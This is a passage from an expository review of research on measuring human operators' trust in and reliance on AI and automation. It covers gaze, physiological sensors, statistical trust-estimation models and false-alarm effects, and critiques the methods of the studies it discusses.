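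Reflexive overrides appear in logs, but they can look like vigilance. In the game analysed by Wauters, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% of all players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The other 14% or so caught every threat partly because they blocked so many commands.

Logs seldom record why someone rejected the AI's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 480 rejected code changes in which AI agents had tried to fix performance problems. In 37% of cases, the proposal was closed within a day with no human comment. The reviewer might have tested the fix and found it useless, or might refuse all AI-written code. Some rejections involved no human decision, because the agent Devin closes its own proposals after a period of inactivity.

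A log meant to reveal resistance should record when the AI was available, when someone switched it off, and whether a recommendation was on the screen before the operator acted. It should also distinguish recommendations that a person rejected from those that closed automatically. Asking for a reason after each override would add useful information, though an operator in a hurry may pick whichever reason is quickest to select.

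## What do eye, skin, heart and brain measurements reveal?

An eye tracker can show whether a radiologist looked at the part of an image that the AI marked, which a log of clicks can't. Other sensors record how the radiologist's skin, heart and brain respond during the decision. Researchers hope to estimate trust from these signals without interrupting people to ask. Gaze is the most useful signal so far because it shows what evidence an operator looked at. The others mostly reflect arousal or mental effort, which have many causes besides the AI.

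### Gaze

An eye tracker uses a camera to work out where someone is looking. Software divides the view into areas, such as the road and a dashboard, then records how often and for how long the eyes pause on each. Researchers call these pauses *fixations*. As Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, people who trust automation less should check on it more often.

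The evidence that eye movements reveal trust in automation is encouraging but mixed. Kohn and colleagues cite one study that linked more monitoring of the automation to less trust, and another that linked it to more distrust. However, attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results, so a gaze measure needs testing on each new task before anyone depends on it.

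How useful eye tracking is also depends on the layout of the task. Kohn and colleagues recommend it where the automation has its own area of the view, as a self-driving car's display does. In a mammogram, the AI's mark and the evidence for it are in the same place, so a radiologist who looks there may be checking the AI or simply reading the image.

Where people look can also matter more than how much they look. *Eye, Heart, the Brain*, a study of partially automated driving, reports that drivers who took over control looked more at the automation button or the dashboard, while those who left the car in control looked more at the rear-view mirror. The latter were apparently still watching the traffic, but a detector that counted only glances at the automation's controls might have classed them as complacent.

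Operators can look at evidence without understanding it. In the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues, some students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a false diagnosis. An eye tracker would also have missed their error. Eye tracking is better at identifying operators who accepted a recommendation without looking at the evidence, although those operators may already have known the case.

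### Pupil size

Most eye trackers also measure the pupils, which widen with arousal, surprise and mental effort. Pupils widen in dim light too, so a change in screen brightness can look like a change in the operator's state of mind.

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, used music to test whether pupil size and brain activity reveal trust. They played ten-second clips to 30 people and analysed data from 28. Before each clip, a recommendation system predicted whether the listener would like it. Each person used three systems, which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and rated their trust after every ten songs. Participants trusted the more accurate systems more.

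While people read the predictions, their pupil size was related to how much they went on to like the song. Pupil size differed between the systems only once the music was playing. After the 80% system predicted that someone would dislike a song, their pupils were larger if they liked it. With the 20% system, the pattern reversed.

Cheung and colleagues think the listeners had learned to expect the opposite of what the 20% system predicted, so their pupils responded to surprise in both cases. If so, pupil size may show that someone's expectation has just proved wrong, but it is little help in predicting whether they will accept the next recommendation.

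### Skin conductance

Electrodes on the skin, usually on the fingers, measure how easily a small current passes between them. Sweat makes the current pass more easily. Researchers usually analyse the signal's slowly changing level separately from its quick rises, which last a few seconds.

Skin conductance may indicate trust because working with a trusted partner should be less stressful, so people should sweat less. But people also sweat more when they are enjoying themselves, anxious or busy.

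The results are inconsistent. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, found higher skin conductance when drivers reported more trust, whereas the stress argument predicts lower conductance. The drivers were playing Tetris while a simulated car drove itself, and the researchers suggest this was because those with a more reliable car enjoyed the game more.

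In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of an automated car driving well and making errors. Average trust was about 5.2 out of 7 for the good drive and 3.4 for the bad one, but skin conductance did not change significantly.

### Heart rate

A heart sensor detects either the heart's electrical activity or the pulse of blood through the skin. *Heart rate variability* is the variation in the time between beats. Stress tends to make the heart beat faster and more regularly, so someone working with a system they trust should have a slower, more variable heartbeat.

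Avetisyan and colleagues' participants had higher heart rates when the car made errors. In Ayoub and colleagues' model, by contrast, a higher heart rate and lower variability pointed to more trust. They suggest that the heart speeds up when people shut out their surroundings, as drivers who trusted the car could do to concentrate on Tetris.

Both explanations are plausible, so a fast heartbeat might mean distrust in one task and trust in another. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as the main measure of trust until better evidence supports them.

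### Brain rhythms

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes from brain activity. Researchers often split the signal into frequency bands, such as theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). Theta activity over the front of the brain is associated with monitoring and mental control, so it might show how hard someone is working to keep track of an AI. Blinks, eye movements and tense muscles also produce voltages that can contaminate the recording.

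In the music experiment, frontal theta was lowest with the 80% system, both while people read the prediction and while they listened. People trusted the 50% system more than the 20% system, but theta did not differ significantly between the two, so it was not a simple measure of trust.

Cheung and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may explain the higher theta activity with the 50% system, whose predictions were useless. But that explanation is incomplete. A system that is right only 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, once the listener knows to reverse its predictions. The listeners seemed to have learned to do this, yet their theta activity with the 20% system was closer to that with the 50% system.

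The brain rhythms also did not show whether a particular prediction matched the listener's taste. This seriously limits their use in detecting over-reliance, where the aim is to tell whether the operator has noticed that a particular recommendation is wrong. The study averaged activity over several seconds, which may have hidden a brief response to an error.

### Blood oxygen in the brain

*Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) shines near-infrared light into the head and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. Active parts of the brain need more oxygen and draw more blood, so the sensor can estimate which areas near the surface are more active.

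Measuring the brain's blood response might detect the effort of checking an AI's recommendation or dealing with doubts about it. But a difficult case can demand the same effort even if the operator has no doubts about the AI. The response also takes several seconds, so it is a poor way to follow quick decisions.

Kohn and colleagues consider brain measures promising but recommend them mainly for research into how trust works, not for routine use.

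### An early trust sensor

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, combined EEG and skin conductance to build one of the first trust sensors. They recorded 48 adults and analysed data from 45. Participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. On each trial, the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

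The researchers trained models to classify one-second stretches of the recordings as trust or distrust. The general model used the same 12 measurements for everyone and was 71.22% accurate on average. The individual model used measurements chosen separately for each person and was 78.55% accurate, ranging from about 62% for one person to 100% for others.

Even the general model had to be trained separately on each person's own data, so a new operator would have to complete a recording session with both reliable and unreliable advice before the sensor could work.

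The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers labelled all data from the reliable block as trust and all data from the unreliable block as distrust, whichever button the participant pressed. They justified this with an online experiment in which people's average responses followed the detector's reliability, but an individual who doubted a reliable detector was still labelled as trusting it.

The two blocks also came one after the other, so a program trained on one person's data could have told them apart by anything that changed over time, such as tiredness or a loosening electrode. The one-second stretches overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so the test stretches often included half a second of data used in training. The reported accuracy is probably too high even for the same people doing the same task.

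### Predicting drivers' trust after misses

Ayoub and colleagues used the drivers' own trust ratings as labels. They recruited 74 students for a driving simulator study and had usable data from 59. The car drove itself through eight events, and the drivers were supposed to take over when it issued a request. All eight requests were justified for one group, four were false alarms for another, and for a third the car failed to warn of four of the eight hazards.

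The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. The average was 8.0 with justified requests, 7.7 with false alarms and 5.6 with misses. Because false alarms had not significantly lowered trust, the researchers left the false-alarm group out of their prediction model and trained it only on the other 37 drivers. The results therefore do not show whether sensors can detect the effects of false alarms.

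The model used gaze, heart rate and skin conductance to predict whether each rating would indicate trust (5 or higher) or distrust (below 5). It achieved an *F1 score* of 89.1%. This score combines the share of the model's "trust" predictions that were correct with the share of trust ratings it identified.

The signals contained information about trust, but much less than the F1 score suggests. Because 78% of the ratings were trusting, predicting "trust" every time would have produced an F1 score of 87.8%. The published figures also imply that the model recognised only about 31% of the distrustful ratings. With equal numbers of trusting and distrustful ratings, it was 74.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

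### Six sensors and 12 people

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, used many more sensors. They had 12 people supervise a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time, depending on the session. Participants could review its evidence and disagree with it while they chose places for the satellites to photograph.

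Each person completed four sessions on different days. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and the person moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system. This produced 2,304 trust ratings. Sensors recorded their eye and heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG and fNIRS. The model could also use their clicks and background information such as age and personality scores.

The researchers kept one trial in six out of the training data and used it to test the model. They measured its accuracy with Q², which compares the model's errors on unseen data with the errors from guessing the average rating every time:

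Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared differences from the average)

Rindfuss and colleagues' model had an average Q² of 0.64, which means its squared errors were 64% smaller than those from guessing the average. Q² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that is no better than guessing the average, and negative for one that is worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was about 0.13, compared with about 0.21 for guessing the average.

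It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the body sensors, because the study did not compare the full model with one that used only clicks and background information. The model kept 11 of the 16 measures (69%) based mainly on clicks and the course of the task, compared with 44% of the fNIRS measures and 28% of the EEG measures. The available measures even included people's own ratings, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system.

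The model was also less accurate for people whose trust changed sharply, and those sudden changes are probably the most important for a live system to detect.

### Why test on unseen people?

A model can get a high Q² by learning who usually gives high ratings. Suppose one operator rates their trust at 0.7 and 0.9, while another rates theirs at 0.3 and 0.5. Guessing the overall average of 0.6 every time gives squared errors that add up to 0.20 (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01).

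Suppose a model always predicts 0.8 for the first operator and 0.4 for the second. Each prediction is wrong by 0.1, so the squared errors add up to 0.04. The model's Q² is 0.80 (1 − 0.04/0.20), even though it has detected no change in either person's trust. It would have no personal average to use for a third operator.

Rindfuss and colleagues tested their model on unseen trials, but these came from the same 12 people who had supplied the training data. The model kept 14 background measures, which could be enough to identify each person. Some of its success may therefore come from identifying who was giving the rating. The researchers say its predictions got worse when they removed all of one person's data from training, but they do not report a Q² for that test.

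Testing a model on the same people it was trained on can make a weak model look accurate. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded heart rate, gaze and facial expressions from 31 people in a simulated self-driving car. Their best model predicted trust on a ten-point scale with 94.4% accuracy. But each person gave only 17 ratings, and the researchers filled in the values between them. They then cut the recordings into ten-second windows that started every tenth of a second, so neighbouring windows shared 99% of their data.

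Bhalla and colleagues do not report keeping each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set. If nearly identical windows appeared in both, the model could score well by matching them. The result is also open to doubt because the same signals explained at most 17% of the variation in people's comfort, even though comfort and trust ratings were strongly related.

| Study | People used for the model | What the model predicted | Test on unseen people |
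|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | 45 | Whether the system was in its reliable or unreliable block | Only the choice of measurements, since each person had their own classifier |
| Ayoub | 37 | High or low trust rating | None reported |
| Rindfuss | 12 | Trust rating on a slider | Predictions got worse, but no score reported |
| Bhalla | 31 | Trust rating from 1 to 10 | None reported |

A fair test would train the model on some people and test it on others, then repeat this until everyone has been in the test group. If operators will calibrate the sensor before using it, the test could include a short calibration for each new person. Any later data from that person should stay out of the training set.

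### Wearing and calibrating the sensors

Rindfuss and colleagues had participants wear finger electrodes, heart sensors, a chest band, eye-tracking glasses and a cap with brain sensors. They acknowledge that nobody could realistically wear all of this at work, and hope that one or two sensors might do almost as well.

Even a smaller set of sensors can be awkward to use. Akash and colleagues cleaned participants' skin with alcohol, applied conductive cream to the scalp electrodes and asked people to keep their hands still. Cheung and colleagues' participants could not wear glasses. Ayoub and colleagues lost data from 15 of their 74 participants because the sensors or the simulator malfunctioned. Avetisyan and colleagues excluded one person with a condition that causes excessive sweating and four others because of calibration errors.

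Researchers can exclude people whose signals are unusable, but a hospital has to keep supervising its AI even when sweat makes a radiologist's skin readings unusable. Cameras avoid most of the discomfort of wearing sensors, and some production cars already use them to monitor drivers. Any workplace system would also have to comply with legal limits on biometric monitoring.

The measurements also need to be calibrated for each person because people's normal signals differ. A heart rate of 80 beats a minute might be restful for one operator and a sign of stress for another. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded people at rest before each session and before individual trials, then tried eight ways of adjusting for their usual signals. Some used a person's average during the task, which a live system would not have at the start of a shift.

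A resting measurement shows what is normal for an operator, but not what a change means. If the operator's heart rate rises by ten beats a minute, they might distrust the AI or have just climbed the stairs. Telling these causes apart would require examples of how that operator responds to good and bad advice, and a calibration based on those examples could become outdated as the operator gained experience or the AI changed.

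### Trust, workload, fatigue or stress?

The simulator study by Ayoub and colleagues shows how easily workload can be mistaken for trust. Drivers whose car missed hazards received half as many takeover requests, which Ayoub and colleagues suggest may have reduced their workload and affected their heart rate variability. A model trained to distinguish these drivers from the others could have learned partly from differences in workload rather than trust.

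Rindfuss and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate measures of divided attention from workload. An operator who looks away from the AI to do another task might trust it, or might have no time to check it. A tired operator may also look less often without having changed their opinion of the AI.

Over-reliance could also occur in opposite bodily states. A radiologist may accept an AI's wrong mark on a scan while rushed and stressed. An operator watching an uneventful screen may accept a wrong recommendation because they are relaxed and have stopped checking. A detector that treated low arousal as a sign of over-reliance would miss the radiologist and might flag someone who was calmly doing good work.

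Researchers could separate these causes by varying the workload and the AI's accuracy independently, for example by giving operators good and bad advice under both light and heavy workloads. Models that combine several signals over time could also use information about the task, but they would still need training data in which workload and trust did not always change together.

### Would the operator accept a wrong recommendation?

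Most of these studies predicted how much people said they trusted a system. Even predicting this perfectly would not show whether someone was about to accept a wrong recommendation. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's accuracy but followed most of its wrong directives, so a perfect measure of their trust might have indicated too little trust while they were over-relying on the aid.

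The sensors also measure only the operator. To judge whether the operator trusts the AI too much, a reliance detector would need separate information about the AI's accuracy on that kind of case.

*Eye, Heart, the Brain* comes closer to measuring reliance, because it compares drivers who took over with drivers who did not. Those who took over reported lower trust and differed from the others in gaze, heart rate variability and brain activity. Some of these differences appeared before the driving scenario began, so they might help predict who will intervene. But taking over is not always correct. A driver who takes control from a car that is driving well may be showing resistance, while one who leaves a failing car in control is over-relying on it.

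In Akash and colleagues' experiment, participants chose "trust" or "distrust" on every trial, and about half of the detector's reports in the unreliable block were wrong. The researchers could therefore have tested over-reliance more directly, by checking whether the signals just before each choice predicted when someone would accept a wrong report.

A stronger study would use professionals and planted errors, and test the model on people whose data was not used to train it. It should also compare the sensors with simpler measures, such as the share of necessary evidence the operator opened. If the sensors did no better, operators would have little reason to wear them.

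## How does a system estimate reliance from moment to moment?

One click or glance reveals little about an operator's reliance, so many researchers feed a series of observations into a model that keeps a running estimate. Most of these models estimate trust, and some then predict whether the operator will rely on the AI next. The trust estimates can match people's own ratings fairly closely when the model is given occasional new ratings, but they are much less accurate without them. Researchers have rarely checked whether the estimates predict who will accept a wrong recommendation.

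### A hidden state and two rules

Nobody can observe trust directly, so these models treat it as a *hidden state*. One rule describes how events, such as an error by the AI, change the state, and another describes how the state affects behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation. The system records the events and the behaviour and estimates the state from them.

*When To Seek Help* (2024) uses a simple model of people supervising a robot that can attempt a task alone or ask for help. The model treats a person's trust as either high or low, and trust changes with their experience of the robot. Trust and task difficulty together determine the probability that the person will rely on the robot.

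Suppose a system starts with a 50% probability that an operator's trust is high. Operators with high trust accept 90% of recommendations, and those with low trust accept 40%. If this operator accepts one, the probability of high trust rises to 69% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20)). Then the AI makes an obvious error. If the system's model includes a 30% chance that such an error turns high trust into low trust, the probability falls to 48%.

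Some models include hidden states besides trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) adds workload, and other models add the operator's self-confidence. The extra states matter because a busy operator may accept a recommendation without trusting it, and a model that includes only trust would count that acceptance as trust.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a *Beta distribution*, a curve that spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each success by the AI increases *a* and each failure increases *b*. A failure usually adds more to *b* than a success adds to *a*, because failures tend to change people's trust more.

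Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*.

| Event | a | b | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Six successes | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| One failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 30 more successes | 40 | 4 | 0.91 |

Trust takes 30 successes to recover from one failure. A second failure after those successes would lower it only to 0.85 (40/47), because the operator has much more experience with the AI. The estimate also becomes more certain, as its standard deviation falls from 0.08 after the first six successes to 0.04 at the end, although the mean is the same at both points.

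If the AI's accuracy *r* stays constant, trust under these weights eventually settles at r / (r + 3(1 − r)), which is 0.75 for an AI that is right 90% of the time. A trust rating of 0.75 is a point on a questionnaire scale and doesn't necessarily correspond to an expected accuracy of 75%, so it doesn't show that the operator trusts the AI too little.

The model does not account for the order of outcomes, so thirty-six successes and one failure give the same estimate whether the failure came first or last. The estimate would also change slowly if an update made the AI worse, and Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the AI's ability never changes.

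The researchers tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, with help from an imperfect threat detector. Each person rated their trust after every one of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

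The Beta model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had removed the operator's behaviour from the older models' inputs so that all three models used the same information.

These are small errors, but trust often settles after the first few trials, so repeating a person's last rating might also have worked well. The researchers didn't make that comparison. The model also failed for some people. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their ratings kept swinging, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

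The model requires immediate feedback on whether the AI was right, which is rarely available in live work. It also lacks the second rule, which links trust to behaviour, so it predicts what operators will say about the AI but not what they will do.

### Does every success or failure change trust?

In the Beta model, every outcome changes trust at least slightly, but the trust people report often doesn't change at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, people learned whether the AI had been right and then reported, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave the same number as before.

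On average, people's reports moved about half as far as a Beta model of this kind predicted (a slope of 0.49). The average is low because most of the time people didn't change their report at all. When they did, they changed it by roughly the amount the model predicted (a slope of 0.95).

People may still have learned something in the other two-thirds of cases, when the rating stayed the same. Someone who starts with a = 8 and b = 2, and counts successes and failures equally, would move from 80% to about 82% after a success, but would leave the slider at 80 if they answer in steps of five. Biswas and colleagues warn that their data cannot separate real inertia from rounding or small changes that people didn't bother to report. They found that ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. A model fitted to ratings should probably predict first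 whether the rating will change, and then by how much.

### Kalman filters for drivers' trust

A *Kalman filter* is a standard method for tracking something that changes, such as an aircraft's position, from imprecise measurements. It predicts the next value, takes a measurement, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

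gain = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

Suppose the filter predicts that a driver's trust is 60 out of 100, with a variance of 100, and the driver's behaviour suggests 80, with a variance of 300. The gain is 0.25, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 60 to 80, which gives 65. Its variance falls to 75, because the new estimate combines two pieces of evidence. If the behaviour were a more precise guide to trust, the estimate would move further towards 80.

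Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, list three Kalman filters among earlier methods for estimating trust. One estimated drivers' trust in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes needed them to take over. It used measurements of how much of the time drivers looked at a side task, how well they did at it, and how long they left the automation on. It treated the car's correct warnings, false alarms and misses as events that changed trust.

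The filter relied on the strong assumptions that trust and behaviour had a straight-line relationship and that random errors followed a bell curve. Eighty people drove the simulator. The developers fitted the filter to data from 76 of them and tested it on the other four. The typical error was below 10 points out of 100 for one driver and below 20 for the other three. Four people are too few to show how well the filter would work in general, and an error of nearly 20 points could easily hide the difference between moderate and high trust.

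One of the four drivers reported less trust after a false alarm, but then used the automation more and spent more time on the side task, so the filter's estimate went up. The increase was a mistake as an estimate of trust, but it may have been a more useful sign of reliance than the driver's own report.

### Trust, risk and workload with personal thresholds

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, estimated three hidden states: trust, perceived risk and workload. They call the model hybrid because these states vary continuously, while reliance is either on or off. Trust changes every second according to this rule, and the other two states follow rules of the same form:

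next trust = A × current trust + B × road difficulty + C

Road difficulty is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below a second threshold, or workload is above a third. Each driver's model has 12 parameters, made up of three numbers for each state (trust, perceived risk and workload) and the three thresholds.

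For a hypothetical driver with A = 0.98, B = −0.006 and C = 0.015, trust settles at 0.75 on an easy road and drifts down towards 0.45 in a construction zone. If the driver's trust threshold is 0.60, trust falls below it after 35 seconds in the zone. The model then predicts that the driver will switch the automation off, unless low perceived risk or high workload gives them another reason to keep it on.

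The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 16 people, who drove a simulator and rated the three states at some of the intersections. The models reproduced all three sets of ratings well for nine people, and matched whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13. For three of those 13, the models predicted no switching at all, which can still give high accuracy when a person seldom switches.

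A harder test used the first half of the drive to predict the second half, for the seven people whose models had fitted best. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them. For the others it was 67%, 41% and 36%, and the last two are worse than a coin toss. One of these drivers had reported the same workload throughout the first half, so the model could not learn what would change it.

### A range instead of a single number

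The set-based estimator that Jeevanandam and Jain published in August 2026 uses the same three states and a similar driving task. It keeps a range of possible values for the driver's state instead of one best guess. It assumes only that errors never exceed a certain size, which it estimates from each driver's earlier ratings, whereas Kalman filters assume that errors follow a particular probability distribution.

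Suppose a driver's trust could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70. At the next step, the system widens the range to 0.45–0.75 to allow for unknown influences. The automation is on, and this driver has previously used it only with trust above 0.60, so the system narrows the range to 0.60–0.75. If the driver then reports a trust of 0.30, no value fits all the evidence. The system treats that as proof that its model of the driver is wrong, and fits a new one.

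This ability to detect its own failure is an advantage over a single number, but a range can also be right merely because it is wide. Jeevanandam and Jain report results for 14 of their 20 participants. For four of them, the range agreed with every later self-report. In two of those four cases it covered more than a third of all possible states, whereas in the best case it covered only 0.4%. Agreement was at least 75% for 11 people and only 50% for two. Each agreement percentage probably comes from only a few self-reports.

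The researchers also predicted whether the automation would be on 15 to 60 seconds later. They scored the predictions with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random moment when the automation was on than to a random moment when it was off. Guessing would score 0.5. At 60 seconds, the set-based estimator averaged 0.82, and a particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses about the driver's state, averaged 0.76. The scores varied by about 0.2 from person to person, so a gap of 0.06 among so few people could be luck. The researchers did not compare either method with the obvious baseline of predicting that drivers will keep doing what they are doing now.

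Three of the missing participants had never switched the automation on or off during the part of the drive used for fitting, so the method had no switches to learn from. This is a serious gap because a reliance detector is most useful for assessing operators who always accept or always refuse.

Neither of these driving studies could test for over-reliance. In both, the automation drove the whole route without a mistake, so leaving it on was never wrong.

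### Five estimators that never ask the operator

Estimating trust from decisions alone would avoid interrupting the work to ask for ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with people who each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, people learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers used 45 sessions to develop five estimators and another 30 to test them.

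They scored how well each estimator picked out moments of high and low trust with *F1*, which combines two other measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged moments that really were high-trust moments, and *recall* is the share of high-trust moments that the estimator flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose trust is high at 20 of 100 moments. An estimator flags 30 moments as high-trust and is right about 12. It misses eight high-trust moments and wrongly flags 18 others, so its precision is 0.40 (12/30), its recall is 0.60 (12/20) and its F1 is 0.48.

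| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five decisions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the person's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running average of AI successes and failures | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same, weighted by the AI's stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

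The best correlation, 0.51, means the estimator accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that the record of interactions is not enough to predict high and low trust accurately.

An F1 score also depends on how common the target is. Flagging all 100 moments in the example would take no skill and give an F1 of 0.33. Flagging every moment would score much higher where high trust is the norm, as it was among the drivers whose bodily signals Ayoub and colleagues recorded.

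The five estimators had the same kind of information about the AI's successes and failures as Guo and Yang's Beta model, but they lacked ratings from the person whose trust they were estimating. The tasks and scores differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the Beta model's accuracy probably came from those ratings. The estimators were also simple, and a better one might use response times or what people said to the AI.

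### What would make an estimate usable?

A system should state the uncertainty of its estimates, and someone should check that the stated uncertainty is accurate. If the system gives 90% ranges for trust, about 90% of later ratings should fall inside them. The Beta model's ranges narrow over many trials, even for an oscillator whose ratings it cannot predict, so a narrow range alone doesn't show that an estimate is reliable. When the range is wide, the system should ask the operator or wait for more evidence before changing anything on the screen.

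The estimate also has to fit the individual. Ayoub and colleagues say their model needs to perform better before anyone uses it in practice, and suggest starting with a group model and adjusting it to each driver. Guo and Yang's method already works this way. Increasing the initial training from 20 trials to 40 reduced its average error only from 0.071 to 0.068, so a short calibration may be enough for people whose trust follows the usual pattern, though it won't help much with others.

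Even a system that estimated trust perfectly would still need to determine whether the trust was excessive. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to do this in *CRiDiT* with a chatbot that handled hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their system calculated one score for the user's trust, mostly from whether the user accepted the chatbot's answers, and another for the chatbot's trustworthiness. It reported over-trust when the trust score exceeded the trustworthiness score by more than a set amount.

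This comparison proved unreliable in 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps. The chatbot's score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task in hand, and setting stricter limits for riskier tasks did not make the system respond to risk as intended. Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should compare the underlying evidence instead of subtracting one score from the other. Counting acceptances as trust is also a problem, because a user who checks every answer and accepts the good ones will get a high trust score and may then appear to trust the chatbot too much.

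An estimate of reliance should, above all, predict when an operator will accept wrong advice. Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that trust is a useful but limited predictor. Among doctors who had first disagreed with the AI, those with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Because even the doctors with high trust rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses, a system that intervened whenever trust was high would usually interrupt someone who was about to make the right decision.

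Researchers could run such a test by planting errors and recording the estimate just before each one. The estimate should also predict mistakes better than the operator's past acceptance rate, which is easy to calculate.

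## How are false alarms weighed in safety-critical settings?

A system that estimates reliance will sometimes make a false detection, interrupting an operator whose judgement is sound. The AI that advises the operator makes a similar mistake, a false alarm, when it warns of a tumour or a missile that isn't there. Both mistakes waste the operator's attention and may lead the operator to ignore the next warning. Most of the evidence concerns false alarms.

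### Acting on a warning and relying on silence

An alarm system's silence suggests that nothing is wrong, so Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to alarm systems. *Compliance* is acting when the warning sounds. *Reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense of the word, is taking no precautions while the system is silent. A radiologist who calls a patient back because the software marked an image is complying, and one who skims images because the software left them unmarked is relying on it.

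In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance with alarms, and misses should weaken only reliance on silence. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast may still never miss a fire, so its owner can trust it when it is quiet.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people respond this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the others had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

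| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silent trials that were right | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose aid often missed failures still responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded about four times slower, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

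False alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the aid's silence. The aid that was prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their joystick error before any alarm or failure averaged 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and no more than 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but both groups were clearly looking away from the joystick task.

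Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may damage trust in the whole system. They also suggest that the students were reading the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because an alarm came in nine trials out of ten. Most workplace alarms are much rarer, so false alarms may have less effect outside the laboratory on how much people rely on the alarm's silence.

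Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from many such experiments. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct, the share that people followed without checking rose by about seven points. For periods without an alarm, the corresponding rise was about nine points. People adjusted to both kinds of error, but by somewhat less than the change in accuracy.

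### The cry-wolf effect

If false alarms are frequent enough, people may respond late to real ones or ignore them. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Schuler describes an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which some participants ignored every alarm when only 25% were real.

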